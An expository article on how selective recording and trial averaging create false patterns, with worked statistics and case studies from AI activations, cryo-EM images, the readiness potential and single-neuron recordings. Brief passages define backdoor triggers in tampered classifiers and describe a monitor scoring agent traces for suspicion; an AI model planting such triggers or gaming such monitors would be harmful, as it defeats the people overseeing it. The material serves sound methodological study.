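# Selection and averaging artefacts in neural network activations and behaviour logs

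## How averaging and selective recording change what data show

Selection and averaging artefacts are patterns in data that come from how researchers gathered or summarised the records, not from the system they studied. An averaging artefact appears when the mean of many records has a size or shape that no single record has. A selection artefact appears when researchers keep only some records, by a rule connected with what they want to measure. Statisticians have long known about both problems. Neuroscientists have encountered them in brain recordings, and people who study artificial neural networks now encounter them in activations and behaviour logs.

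### Runs, activations, traces and triggers

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, carried out by units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, called its activation on that input. Researchers also refer to the activation of a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many units. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. Software then picks one fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

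People who work with language models rarely trust a single answer. Participants in the interviews behind *Beyond One Output* (2026) judged prompts by looking at many outputs. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts into ChatGPT by hand hundreds of times to find its rarer behaviours. Another complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from a different one.

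A run is one execution that yields one record. It may be a model answering a prompt, an agent (a language model that can use tools and act over many steps) attempting a task, the whole training of a network, or, in neuroscience, one trial of an experiment. The AI company Anthropic calls an attempt at a task a "trial", and its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the complete record of a trial. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. A trace is the text of a model's reasoning and actions in one run, in order. A log, in the broader sense, is the collection of records an operator keeps from many runs, and it may leave out most of those runs.

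The trigger is the event or threshold that causes someone to keep or analyse a stretch of data, such as a button press, a suspicious word or a score above 90. It need not affect the model. Security researchers use the same word for a secret input that activates a backdoor an attacker has planted in a model. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the example under *backdoor pattern* is a square of white pixels that makes a tampered image classifier give the label the attacker wants. According to the glossary's entry for *trojan*, such a trigger must be rare in normal use, or people would notice.

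### Ten prompts and their mean

Suppose a researcher alters one activation inside a language model and measures how much the model's score for the correct answer changes on ten prompts. The score rises by 2 on seven prompts and falls by 2 on three. The mean change is (7 × 2 − 3 × 2) / 10 = +0.8, but the score didn't change by 0.8 on any prompt, and on three it fell.

The figure of +0.8 is nevertheless correct as the expected change for a prompt drawn at random from this population. It may be all that someone needs if they must choose one setting for all the prompts and care only about the total. But it depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the intervention. With five prompts of each kind the mean would be 0, and with nine to one it would be +1.6, with no change in the model.

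An intervention can have a positive mean effect when it works on only part of the data, so the mean does not show that the same mechanism was at work throughout. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives the example of combining a data set on which an intervention works with one on which it does not. The mean over the combined set can still be positive, and a researcher who looks only at the mean will believe the hypothesis holds for both parts. The note's author had run into this with a feature, a direction that an automatic method had picked out of a model's activations. It seemed important for a task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something, but it took part only in sentences with one of the two possible orders of names.

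The information lost by averaging also matters when someone uses the mean in a further calculation. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, for an average of 70%. If the success rate were 70% on every task, the agent would pass three attempts in a row 34% of the time (0.7³). The actual rate across the two tasks is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, which is 43%.

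*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) examines how language models' willingness to cooperate changes with payoff size and prompt language. The models responded in opposing ways, and pooling their results muted the differences. According to the paper, the pooled curve describes "an artificial average agent that no real model resembles". In one analysis, a single model, Grok, accounted for most of the shared effect of payoff size. In another, a detectable pooled effect remained after any one model was removed. These findings are compatible because the models as a group showed an effect that described the individual models poorly.

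Averaging time courses across runs can make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose an activation jumps from 0 to 1 in each of four runs, at step 2 in the first and at steps 4, 6 and 8 in the others. The mean rises by a quarter at each of those steps. With more runs and more varied jump times, the mean becomes a smooth slope, which can be mistaken for a gradual build-up within each run.

Averaging is the right tool when each record is one common response plus independent noise. The i-th measurement is then Xᵢ = μ + εᵢ, where μ is the response and the εᵢ are independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean of n measurements typically differs from μ by about σ/√n. If σ is 2, averaging 100 measurements reduces the typical error to 0.2. Neuroscientists average for much the same reason, as Mark Humphries explains in The Transmitter's *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*.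 A neuron emits only a few spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal) around any one event, and the number varies between repetitions, so a single trial shows very little.

Humphries objects that a neuron never receives the average, only the spikes that reach it at that moment. Likewise, a later layer in an artificial network computes from the activations of the current run and has no access to the mean over a thousand other runs.

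The assumption of one common response fails for the ten prompts, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Ten thousand prompts in the same proportion would reduce the standard error to about 0.02, but the mean would still be 0.8, and no prompt moves by that amount. The informal note recommends reporting the variance beside the mean, which helps. The variance here is 3.36, whereas it would be zero if every prompt had moved by 0.8. But a large variance could come from either noise or real differences between prompts. To tell them apart, the researcher has to repeat each prompt. If the same three keep moving by −2, noise is not the explanation.

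### Keeping only some of the records

If X is a quantity that varies from run to run, E[X] is its mean over all runs. The mean over only the recorded runs is a different quantity, E[X | recorded], where the bar means "given that". For example, the mean of a fair die is 3.5, but if an assistant records only the fives and sixes, the mean of the recorded rolls is 5.5, no matter how many times the assistant rolls.

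There is an exact expression for the difference. Let R be 1 when a run enters the record and 0 when it does not. Then

E[X | R = 1] − E[X] = Cov(X, R) / P(R = 1),

where the covariance, Cov(X, R), measures how far X and R rise and fall together. For the die the covariance is 2/3 and the recorded share is 1/3, which gives the gap of 2. When recording has nothing to do with X the covariance is zero and the gap disappears: an assistant who writes down only the rolls made before noon will get 3.5. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, state the condition in similar terms. Selective analysis is legitimate, they write, if the results would be statistically independent of the selection criterion in the absence of a real effect.

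Because of the division by P(R = 1), even a weak correlation between X and recording can shift the mean substantially when few runs are recorded. If only 1% of runs are recorded, a correlation of 0.1 shifts the mean of X by about one standard deviation. A log of flagged runs has this bias for anything correlated with the flag. It also lacks the base rate, which is the frequency of the behaviour among all runs.

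Selection on a noisy measurement also causes regression to the mean. Suppose a second program, the monitor, reads each trace and gives it a suspicion score, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Half of the variance comes from the tasks, since some draw out more suspicious behaviour than others. The other half is chance, from random choices within the run and inconsistency in the monitor. The operator keeps the top 1% of runs, which score above about 73 and average about 77. If the operator then repeats the same tasks with the same model, the new traces score about 63 on average.

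Nobody changed anything between the two passes. A run gets into the top 1% partly because of its task and partly by luck, and on the second pass the task is the same while the luck is new. If ρ is the share of the variance that repeats, the expected second score after a first score of s is

50 + ρ(s − 50).

With ρ = 1 the average score does not fall, and with ρ = 0 it falls to 50. The second average is the better estimate for these tasks because nobody used the second scores to choose them. If the operator had added a new safety instruction between the two measurements, the instruction would have seemed to cause the 13-point drop.

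*Regression to the mean* (2005), a paper for epidemiologists, explains that the effect can make natural variation look like real change. The effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger, and when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its first measurement. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a hypothetical study in which a manipulation leaves the average firing of a group of neurons unchanged. The researchers then sort the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. These changes look like two opposite responses to the manipulation, but noise alone could have produced both through regression to the mean.

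### Averaging what selection has kept

When researchers average records that they have already selected, the errors from selection and averaging compound. Selection slightly shifts the expected value of a record, from E[X] to E[X | recorded]. Noise hides this shift in a single record, but averaging n records reduces the noise to σ/√n and leaves the shift unchanged.

The effect is clearest in records made of many numbers, such as images. Structural biologists determine the shapes of molecules from very noisy electron-microscope images of frozen samples. To find the molecules, software often compares each patch of the image with a template of the expected shape and keeps every patch whose correlation with the template is above a threshold. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, applied this procedure to a three-dimensional image that contained only noise. They used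 50 rotated copies of one protein as templates, extracted 20,000 patches and passed them to a standard reconstruction algorithm. The reconstructed structure had a correlation of 0.9 with the protein.

A simplified calculation with a single template shows where the protein came from. Each patch in the experiment had 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 values, so a patch of pure noise with variance 1 is a vector of length about 118. A patch that passes the threshold of 3.5 has, on average, a component of about 3.75 along the template, so its correlation with the template is about 0.03, too small to see. Averaging 20,000 such patches preserves the component of 3.75 but shrinks the noise in all other directions by a factor of about 141, to a total length of roughly 0.8, which raises the correlation to about 0.98.

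Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory prove a general version. The kept patches follow the distribution of the original noise conditional on the patch having passed. For ordinary white noise, the averages that the software computes from these patches, divided by the threshold, converge to the templates as the number of patches and the threshold grow. A stricter threshold and a larger sample, normally signs of careful work, therefore bring the average closer to what the researcher already expected. Topaz, a widely used picker that relies on a neural network instead of templates, also introduced reproducible structure when they gave it pure noise.

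Averaging can create a false pattern even when no records are discarded. In the "Einstein from noise" experiment, researchers take images of pure noise, shift each one to the position where it best matches a portrait of Einstein, and then average them all. The average resembles Einstein, although it would tend to zero without the shifts. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) shows that the phases of the average (the part of an image's wave decomposition that fixes edges and contours) converge to those of the portrait, with a squared error that falls in inverse proportion to the number of images. This effect was at issue in a dispute over a structure of an HIV molecule published in 2013, in which researchers disagreed about whether the images behind it contained any molecules at all.

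Aligning noisy records before averaging them can create a pattern that the noise alone produced. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) explains more generally that the transformation of each record depends on that record's own noise, so the transformed noise can have a nonzero mean. For example, if we draw ten random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rotate the list so that the largest is at position zero, and average the lists over many repeats, the result is about 1.54 at position zero and about −0.17 everywhere else. The average has a sharp peak even though the numbers are pure noise. An event-locked average, which is the mean of many recordings after each is shifted so that its trigger falls at time zero, can contain the same artefact whenever noise in the recording helps determine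 when the trigger occurs.

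## The readiness potential: brain activity averaged backwards from a movement

The readiness potential, a disputed event-locked average, dates from 1965. Kornhuber and Deecke asked people to make voluntary movements at irregular times of their own choosing, pausing at least 15 seconds between movements but not much more than 25. They recorded the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). No stimulus cued the movements, so the researchers used the movement itself as the trigger for the average.

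The averaged voltage over the motor areas drifted slowly negative, beginning a second or more before the movement. This drift is the readiness potential. It is very hard to see in a single trial because the noise in an EEG recording is about ten times as large. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) report in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* that researchers have needed to average more than 30 trials to see it. The averaged signal is highly repeatable, however, and for decades most researchers took it to be the brain planning and preparing the movement.

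### Libet's inference

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) asked participants to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they liked while watching a fast clock, and to report afterwards what the clock had shown when they first felt the urge to move. On average, the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The readiness potential began about 500 milliseconds before spontaneous movements and about 1,000 milliseconds before movements that participants had planned. Libet concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Many readers took this as evidence against free will.

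The argument works only if the start of the ramp marks something that happened in each trial. As Schurger, Hu and colleagues point out, Libet's readers assumed that the potential follows the decision, that it reflects a real process leading to the movement, and that the process starts where the ramp starts. But the evidence was an average over trials, taken backwards from each movement, so it left out every stretch in which the voltage drifted the same way and no movement followed.

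### Averaging backwards from a high value

Selection of this kind can produce a ramp from any autocorrelated signal, even one that is not building up to anything. Brain activity is autocorrelated, meaning that its value at one moment is correlated with its value a moment earlier.

Let X be a random signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that its statistics are the same at all times (it is stationary), that its values follow bell curves jointly (it is Gaussian), and that values s steps apart have correlation r(s). An earlier value then splits into a part that depends on the present value and a part that does not:

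X(t − s) = r(s) · X(t) + e,

where e is independent of X(t), with mean zero and variance 1 − r(s)². If we now keep only the moments at which the signal stands at some value u, the term e averages out and leaves

E[X(t − s) | X(t) = u] = u · r(s).

The event-locked average is therefore the signal's own autocorrelation, multiplied by the height of the trigger.

For example, the correlation between a signal's values s steps apart might be r(s) = 0.9ˢ. If we average backwards from every moment when the signal is 2 standard deviations above its mean, the average is 0.24 twenty steps earlier, 0.70 ten steps earlier, 1.18 five steps earlier and 1.80 one step earlier. The result is a smooth ramp that steepens towards the event, much like a readiness potential with the sign reversed. Yet the signal has no tendency to climb, because from any positive value x its next value is on average 0.9x, which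 is lower.

The individual runs don't look like their average. Ten steps before the event, their mean is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.94, and about 23% of them are below zero. The ramp in the average also has no definite starting point. Going back in time, the curve declines gradually towards baseline, so the apparent onset depends on how much noise remains in the average and how the researcher defines a departure from baseline.

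The formula also holds for times after the event, so the full average is a symmetrical peak. Researchers who study movements see only its left half, because the movement changes the signal from time zero onwards.

### From the signal to the event

The ramp shows the average signal in cases where the event followed. Determining whether the brain had already decided requires the probability that the event follows, given the signal. This forward prediction is poor in the example.

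Suppose the signal is now at 0.70, its average value ten steps before the event. Ten steps later its expected value is 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The chance that it will then be at or above 2 is about 3.0%, compared with 2.3% if the present value is unknown. Even if the signal is at 1.80, its average value one step before the event, the chance that the next value will be at or above 2 is only about 19%.

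An alarm that sounds whenever the signal is at least 0.70 would catch about 55% of the moments ten steps before a value of 2 or more. But it would sound 24% of the time, and only about 5% of those alarms would be followed by such a value ten steps later. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggest that such false alarms explain why the readiness potential has been little use in devices that try to detect an intention to move from ongoing brain activity. The same calculation applies to a language model's activations averaged backwards from the word "wait".

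Movements require one change to the formula. If a movement begins when a signal first reaches a threshold, then every earlier value in the trial must have been below the threshold. The average becomes

E[X(T − s) | X(T) ≥ u, and X(j) < u for every earlier step j],

and u · r(s) is only an approximation to it. The extra condition removes paths that were already high, so the average is lower before the event and rises more steeply into it. Part of this effect can be worked out exactly. If we require only that the signal was below 2 one step ago and is at or above 2 now, the average is 2.22 at the crossing, 1.64 one step earlier, 1.08 five steps earlier and 0.64 ten steps earlier. Requiring the signal to have stayed below 2 since the trial began lowers the earlier values further. If each trial also starts from a fixed low value, the average includes the climb from that value, and its shape depends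 on how long the trials lasted.

### A noisy signal and a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that the early part of the readiness potential arises in this way. In their model, activity x changes over each small time step Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

The constant I is a steady push towards moving, which reflects the participant's knowledge that the task eventually requires a movement. Later papers call it the imperative. The leak k pulls x back towards zero in proportion to its size, ξ is a new random number at each step, and c scales this noise. The decision to move now occurs when x first reaches a threshold β.

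They fixed c at 0.1 and arrived at I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and β = 0.298, with time in seconds. Without a threshold, x would settle around I/k = 0.22 and fluctuate with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is about 0.8 standard deviations above this level, so ordinary fluctuations soon reach it. The autocorrelation of these fluctuations at a lag of s seconds is e^(−0.5s), which is 0.61 after one second and 0.37 after two, so they last about as long as a readiness potential.

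Sixteen people each completed 50 trials of Libet's task. Two showed no readiness potential, which left 14 for the comparison with EEG. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene chose I, k and β so that the simulated crossing times matched the distribution of the participants' waiting times. Keeping these values, they averaged the simulated runs backwards from the crossing, reversed the sign and compared the result with the measured potential from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the button press. The fit had an r² of 0.96. They left out the last 150 milliseconds because they attribute that activity to carrying out the movement after the threshold has been crossed.

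A high r² between two smooth ramps is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two smooth rises correlate. The stronger evidence is that the parameters came from waiting times rather than the EEG, and that nearby values fit the potential less well.

On this account, the decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the button press, close to when participants said they felt the urge (152 milliseconds before, on average). Libet's gap between decision and awareness disappears because the start of the ramp does not mark a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene attribute the ramp to a "backward selection bias", since the analysis includes only stretches of brain activity that end in a movement.

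### Interrupting people while they wait

If the fluctuations go on all the time, they should also affect movements whose timing a person did not choose. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene tested this by adding clicks at unpredictable moments to Libet's task. They asked participants to move spontaneously as before, but to press the button as fast as possible if they heard a click. The response should be quick when a click arrives while activity is already near the threshold.

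Thirteen participants completed 150 such trials each. The researchers compared the fastest third of the responses to clicks with the slowest third. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative when the response was fast than when it was slow (p < 0.005). Participants couldn't predict the clicks, so they could not have been preparing for them.

Some participants might have been about to move anyway when the click came, so they said "coincidence" whenever this happened, and the researchers excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast and slow responses were spread equally over the length of the trial (p = 0.64), which is evidence against the possibility that readiness grew during each trial and made late responses faster. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene write that their results show the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity, and that further work would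 have to establish that it does.

*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) argues this point further. Nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations in single trials, so they remain a hidden variable of the model. The paper also tests a rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, which draws a random starting point and speed when the trial begins, then moves towards the threshold in a straight line with no further noise. This model also fitted the readiness potential well, and it predicts the result with the clicks, because a signal that has climbed further is closer to the threshold.

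In this rival model, the time of the movement is fixed at the start of the trial, and every trial contains a real ramp. The shape of the average therefore can't show whether the decision came early or late. It also can't rule out other shapes in single trials, because steps at scattered times also average to a ramp.

The group's other main complaint is that summaries of the 2012 model mention the noise but leave out the imperative. The group added up the input from each source until the threshold was reached, and found that the imperative contributed 0.7 on average and the noise contributed 0. This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the sum of mean-zero noise up to the crossing averages zero whatever the other settings, as long as the average waiting time is finite. As the group acknowledges, the noise still accounts for all the differences in timing between trials in this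 model.

In 52.7% of their simulated trials, activity crossed the threshold within 5 seconds, before it would have levelled off. The simulated readiness potential therefore combines selected fluctuations with a real climb at the start of the trial, and the formula u · r(s) describes only the fluctuations. These results correct a common description of the model, in which the imperative first lifts activity to a plateau and random fluctuations then take over.

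### Falling variability before movement

Another challenge came from how much the recordings varied around their mean. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a consistent preparatory process precedes each voluntary action, single trials should become more alike as the action approaches.

Their 22 participants waited for a cloud of dots to start moving left or right, which happened after 2 to 60 seconds. They earned 2 pence for a correct response, or 1 penny if they skipped the wait by pressing both keys. In other blocks, they skipped only when a cross turned red. The timing of this signal was copied from their own earlier skips. Both kinds of skip involved the same movement after similar waits, 7.3 and 7.6 seconds on average, but only one was the participant's own decision.

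The standard deviation across trials fell before both kinds of skip. Khalighinejad and colleagues acknowledge that part of this fall was an artefact, because they had set every trial to zero at the moment of the action, so the spread there had to be zero. But they treated both conditions identically, and the spread fell more before self-initiated skips. The difference was significant from about 1.5 seconds before the action, and an analysis with a different baseline gave consistent results.

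Selection could produce some of this difference. Trials that end at the same threshold must converge as they approach it. In the formula above, the standard deviation s steps before the event is √(1 − r(s)²), which in the example falls from 0.94 at ten steps to 0.81 at five and 0.44 at one. A red cross appears regardless of the signal's level, so cued trials don't converge in this way until the response to the cue begins.

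Khalighinejad and colleagues found that an accumulator could reproduce their data if its input noise decreased before self-initiated actions. With that change, the simulated difference in spread between the conditions correlated at 0.90 with the observed difference across participants. However, they also simulated cued skips as threshold crossings. Selection therefore narrowed the spread in both simulated conditions, so they may have attributed too much of the observed difference to the change in noise.

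Another of their results is harder to explain by selection. Within single trials, the variability of the signal in 100-millisecond windows decreased before self-initiated skips and increased before cued ones. A threshold applied to noise of constant strength would not obviously produce this pattern.

Schurger, Hu and colleagues reply that falling variance is no better evidence of preparation than the ramp was, because a change in the mean or variance before an event is not necessarily preparation for it. This reasoning is correct, but it does not explain why variance falls within single trials. Something does seem to change before people act on their own initiative, and it may be a reduction in noise that makes a threshold crossing more or less likely without determining when it happens.

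### Trials that ended without a movement

Testing whether the ramp predicts movement requires matched controls, which are stretches of data chosen in the same way but not followed by movement. Researchers at Chapman University built an experiment around such controls and published it as a reviewed preprint in 2026.

Fifteen participants watched a slideshow of nature photographs. The word "manual" or "automatic" appeared before each picture. In manual trials, the participant pressed a button to move to the next picture, at any time after roughly three seconds. In automatic trials, the picture changed by itself after a delay that the computer drew from that participant's waiting times in manual trials. The waits were therefore similar in both kinds of trial, but only manual trials ended with a movement. Each participant contributed between 350 and 1,400 trials.

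The traditional average showed the usual ramp before button presses. Three standard methods put its onset at 1.13, 0.77 and 0.53 seconds before the picture changed. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, to tell manual from automatic trials using half a second of EEG at a time. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random manual trial above a random automatic one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

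The score stayed near chance until about 0.1 seconds before the movement, based on a statistical test against baseline, then rose steeply to 0.87 just after it. By the other two methods, the rise began 0.44 and 0.34 seconds before the movement, but these earlier figures were partly an averaging artefact, because a few participants whose scores rose unusually early lifted the mean curve. For the median participant, the score did not rise reliably above chance until 0.02 seconds after the button press.

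### Using an earlier window as the control

In many earlier decoding studies, every trial included a movement. These studies compared the stretch just before the movement with an earlier stretch of the same trial, often two or three seconds before, which they treated as "no movement". When the Chapman researchers did this with their own data, they could decode the upcoming movement about one second earlier on one measure and almost two seconds earlier on another.

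However, both stretches come from trials selected for ending in a movement. By the formula, a window s steps before the event has mean u · r(s). In the example, the mean is 1.18 at five steps and 0.08 at thirty, so a classifier can easily tell the two apart. It learns how far away the event is in records where the event is certain to come, so its success is not evidence that anyone could predict a movement from the signal.

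The researchers demonstrated the error on two simulated data sets of 1,400 trials each. One came from the 2012 accumulator, aligned to threshold crossings. The other was pink noise, a random signal dominated by slow fluctuations, and contained no event. They randomly labelled half the trials "movement" and half "no movement", so the labels carried no information and the matched comparison stayed at chance. But the comparison with an earlier window produced a rising, above-chance score in both data sets. In the accumulator data, taking the reference from just before the start of the trial gave similar results.

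The pink noise shows that the error can occur without a threshold. The researchers attribute it to autocorrelation, since nearby stretches of a slow signal are more alike than distant ones. Subtracting a baseline, a common step in EEG analysis, can turn this into a difference that a classifier can use. The baseline is each trial's average over an early period, here from 4 to 3 seconds before the picture changed. In a signal with variance 1, the difference between two values s steps apart has variance 2(1 − r(s)), which in the example is 0.2 after one step and 1.3 after ten. After subtraction, trials therefore vary more the further they are from the baseline, and a classifier can recognise a late window by this wider spread even if the mean stays the same.

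### How good a match, and what a failure to predict can show

The manual and automatic trials in the slideshow differed in more than the movement. Participants knew from the first word which kind of trial they were in, and they could expect to feel their finger press a button only in manual trials. The researchers answer that these differences can only make the trials easier to tell apart, and so can't explain why the classifier failed.

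This answer covers differences that would give the classifier extra information, but not two processes that happen to look alike. Automatic trials also showed a slight build-up, which one method dated to 1.01 seconds before the picture changed and which the researchers attribute to anticipation of the next picture. If the build-up in manual trials came partly from preparing to move, it could resemble the automatic build-up closely enough to hide the preparation.

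A smaller version of the experiment, with three further participants, came closer to a true match. The task was modelled on Libet's and had no pictures. Participants watched for an urge to move in both kinds of trial, but in automatic trials they let it pass. The results were much the same, although three people are too few to be conclusive.

It is harder to tell whether the classifier could have detected an early signal at all. It did very well just after the movement, but the signals are much larger then. It also distinguished the two instructions while the words were on the screen, with individual scores peaking at about 0.65, so it could detect at least one difference unrelated to moving. The researchers also cite its high early scores in the comparison with an earlier window, but these are weaker evidence because the same comparison gave high scores on data with no signal.

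The threshold account also predicts some early difference. In the worked example, runs have a mean of 0.70 ten steps before they reach 2, while runs chosen at random have a mean of 0. A classifier that measured the signal without noise would score about 0.69. If measurement noise shrinks the gap between the means to a tenth of a standard deviation, a single measurement gives a score of only 0.53. A classifier that combines many electrodes and time points could do better, but either a weak random fluctuation or weak early preparation might produce a score close to 0.5.

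The result therefore counts most strongly against the view that the averaged ramp reflects a commitment that EEG can detect in single trials. The early activity may still be relevant to the movement. Schurger, Hu and colleagues describe another experiment in which people were more likely to report an intention to move when a computer questioned them during a signal resembling the readiness potential than when there was no such signal. The Chapman researchers suggest that early activity may reflect a growing inclination to move, which the person can still abandon. They also allow that individual neurons might carry an early commitment that scalp electrodes can't detect.

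## Single neurons: gradual ramps or sudden steps

An electrode inside the brain can pick up the spikes of a single neuron, which scalp electrodes can't. Because one trial contains few spikes, neuroscientists average these recordings across trials too. In several brain areas, the average firing rate climbs or falls smoothly while an animal makes a decision. Most researchers have taken this ramp to be evidence building up within each trial. Averaging could also produce the ramp from trials in which the rate jumps only once, at a different time in each.

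### The mean and variance of random steps

Suppose the firing rate starts each trial at b and jumps by h at a random time. Let F(t) be the probability that the jump has happened by time t. The rate at time t is then b + h with probability F(t), and b otherwise, so across trials

mean = b + h·F(t)

variance = h²·F(t)·(1 − F(t)).

The mean has the shape of F. If the jump is equally likely at every moment of the trial, the mean is a straight ramp. The variance across trials starts at zero, peaks at h²/4 when half the trials have jumped, and returns to zero once they all have. If every trial followed the same ramp, the variance would be zero throughout.

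If a neuron's rate jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second in each of ten trials, at 100 milliseconds in the first trial, 200 in the second and so on up to 1,000 in the tenth, the mean rate across trials rises by 2 with each jump. Just after 500 milliseconds the mean is 20, although five trials are at 10 and five at 30. The variance across trials is 36 after the first jump, 100 after the fifth, 36 after the ninth and 0 after the tenth.

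A midway peak in the variance across trials therefore rules out a ramp that all trials share, but not every gradual process. If trials climb at different rates to a common ceiling, the variance also rises and then falls as they reach it.

Experimenters can record a neuron's spikes but not its underlying firing rate. They usually assume that the spikes follow a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently and at random given the rate, and the count in a short window has a variance equal to its mean. Differences in rate between trials add to this variance. In the example, a 25-millisecond window just after the fifth jump contains 0.5 spikes on average, so the Poisson variance is 0.5 and the steps add only 0.06. It would take about 500 trials for the added variance to be twice its standard error. In a 200-millisecond window around the same moment, the added variance grows to about 85%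 of the Poisson variance, but a window that wide blurs the difference between a step and a short ramp.

### Comparing models on single trials

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, instead fitted models to the spikes of each trial. The recordings came from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the macaque parietal cortex. The monkey watched a cloud of moving dots, judged their net direction, and reported it by looking at one of two targets. One target lay in the neuron's response field, the part of space to which the neuron responds. The neuron's average firing rate typically rose when the monkey went on to choose that target and fell when it chose the other.

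Latimer and colleagues selected 40 neurons whose responses depended strongly on the choice and whose average responses ramped. In their ramping model, the firing rate takes a random walk with a steady drift and stays at an upper bound if it reaches it. The drift depends on the strength and direction of the motion. The rate wanders on single trials, and only the average across trials is smooth. In their stepping model, the rate starts at an intermediate level and jumps once, up or down, at a random time. The motion affects the direction and timing of the jump. Both models assume Poisson spiking.

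Because the path of the rate is hidden, the fit has to take account of every path that could have produced the observed spikes. Latimer and colleagues did this by random sampling, then compared the models by the deviance information criterion,

DIC = D̄ + p,

where D̄ is −2 times the log-probability of the data, averaged over the plausible parameter values, and p is a penalty for the model's flexibility. The lower value is better, and by convention a difference of more than 10 is strong support. If the penalties are equal, a difference of 10 means that the data are typically about 150 times as probable under the better model.

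The stepping model had the lower value for 31 of the 40 neurons. Support was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. Stepping also accounted better for the average firing rates (R² of 0.94, against 0.78 for ramping) and for the variance across trials (0.40, against −0.49, which is worse than a constant). The inferred steps predicted the monkey's choices better than spike counts did, even though the fitting did not use the choices.

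When Latimer and colleagues aligned each trial to its inferred step, the average firing rate was flat on both sides with a sharp jump between. They acknowledge that this result is less persuasive than their model comparison. The alignment depends on the same noisy spikes that go into the average, so it can sharpen a jump for the same reason that images of pure noise, aligned to a portrait and averaged, come to resemble the portrait.

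### Objections to the ramping model

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, argued from other experiments that LIP neurons do not simply step. In one experiment, monkeys could respond as soon as they were ready. If the firing rate jumped when the decision was complete, it should have stayed at the neutral level on slow trials until just before the eye movement, but the average rate on those trials rose gradually. In another experiment, the evidence came as a sequence of separate shapes. The rate changed by a graded amount after each shape, and the changes did not shrink for later shapes. If each trial contained only one step, the changes should have shrunk, because more trials would already have stepped by the time the later shapes appeared.

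The comment also identified a bias against the ramping model, whose ramp had to start at a fixed time, whereas the jump in the stepping model could occur at any time. Shadlen and colleagues estimated from the monkey's accuracy that it used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of motion in trials lasting 500 to 1,000, so it could have started accumulating evidence at different times in different trials.

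In *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* (2016), Latimer and colleagues replied that these points concerned extrapolations they had not made, and that stepping remained the better statistical description of most of their neurons. This is a fair answer to the evidence from other tasks, but a weaker one to the complaint about the fixed starting time, because that affects the statistical comparison itself.

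Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a more damaging problem with the ramping model, which had an upper bound but no lower one. When the motion favoured the other target, the modelled rate drifted down towards zero and stayed there. The recorded rate levelled off at about 10 spikes per second, so the neurons kept firing late in the trial, when spikes were nearly impossible under the model.

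Such spikes have a large effect on D̄. At 10 spikes per second, a neuron emits four spikes in 400 milliseconds with a probability of 0.20. At 0.5 spikes per second, the probability is about 0.00005, which is about 3,600 times lower. Those 400 milliseconds of one trial therefore change D̄ by 16. A shallower slope in the fitted model can reduce this effect, but the model then misses the early fall in the rate.

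Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this explanation by simulating data from the ramping model and running the original code on them. The comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one data set. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, which left the gradual dynamics unchanged. With this addition, the comparison strongly favoured stepping. The original validation had not revealed the error because its simulated data came from the same ramping model and so never contained the late spikes.

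The 40 real neurons showed the expected pattern. Nine had a low state below 2 spikes per second, and ramping was the better model for five of them. It was the better model for only four of the other 31. The missing lower bound could also explain why the ramping model matched the variance so poorly. To keep the average from falling too far, the fitted model sent some trials up to the upper bound even when the motion pointed strongly the other way. This mixture of high and low trials made the variance grow as the mean fell, whereas in the recordings both fell.

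### How the verdict changed

Latimer, Huk and Pillow (2017), in *No cause for pause*, compared stepping with a ramping model that had a nonzero baseline, and each model was better for roughly half the neurons. They cautioned that stepping still did better when they used only the early part of each trial, and that many of the neurons for which the better model changed from stepping to ramping did not have a classical ramp in their averages.

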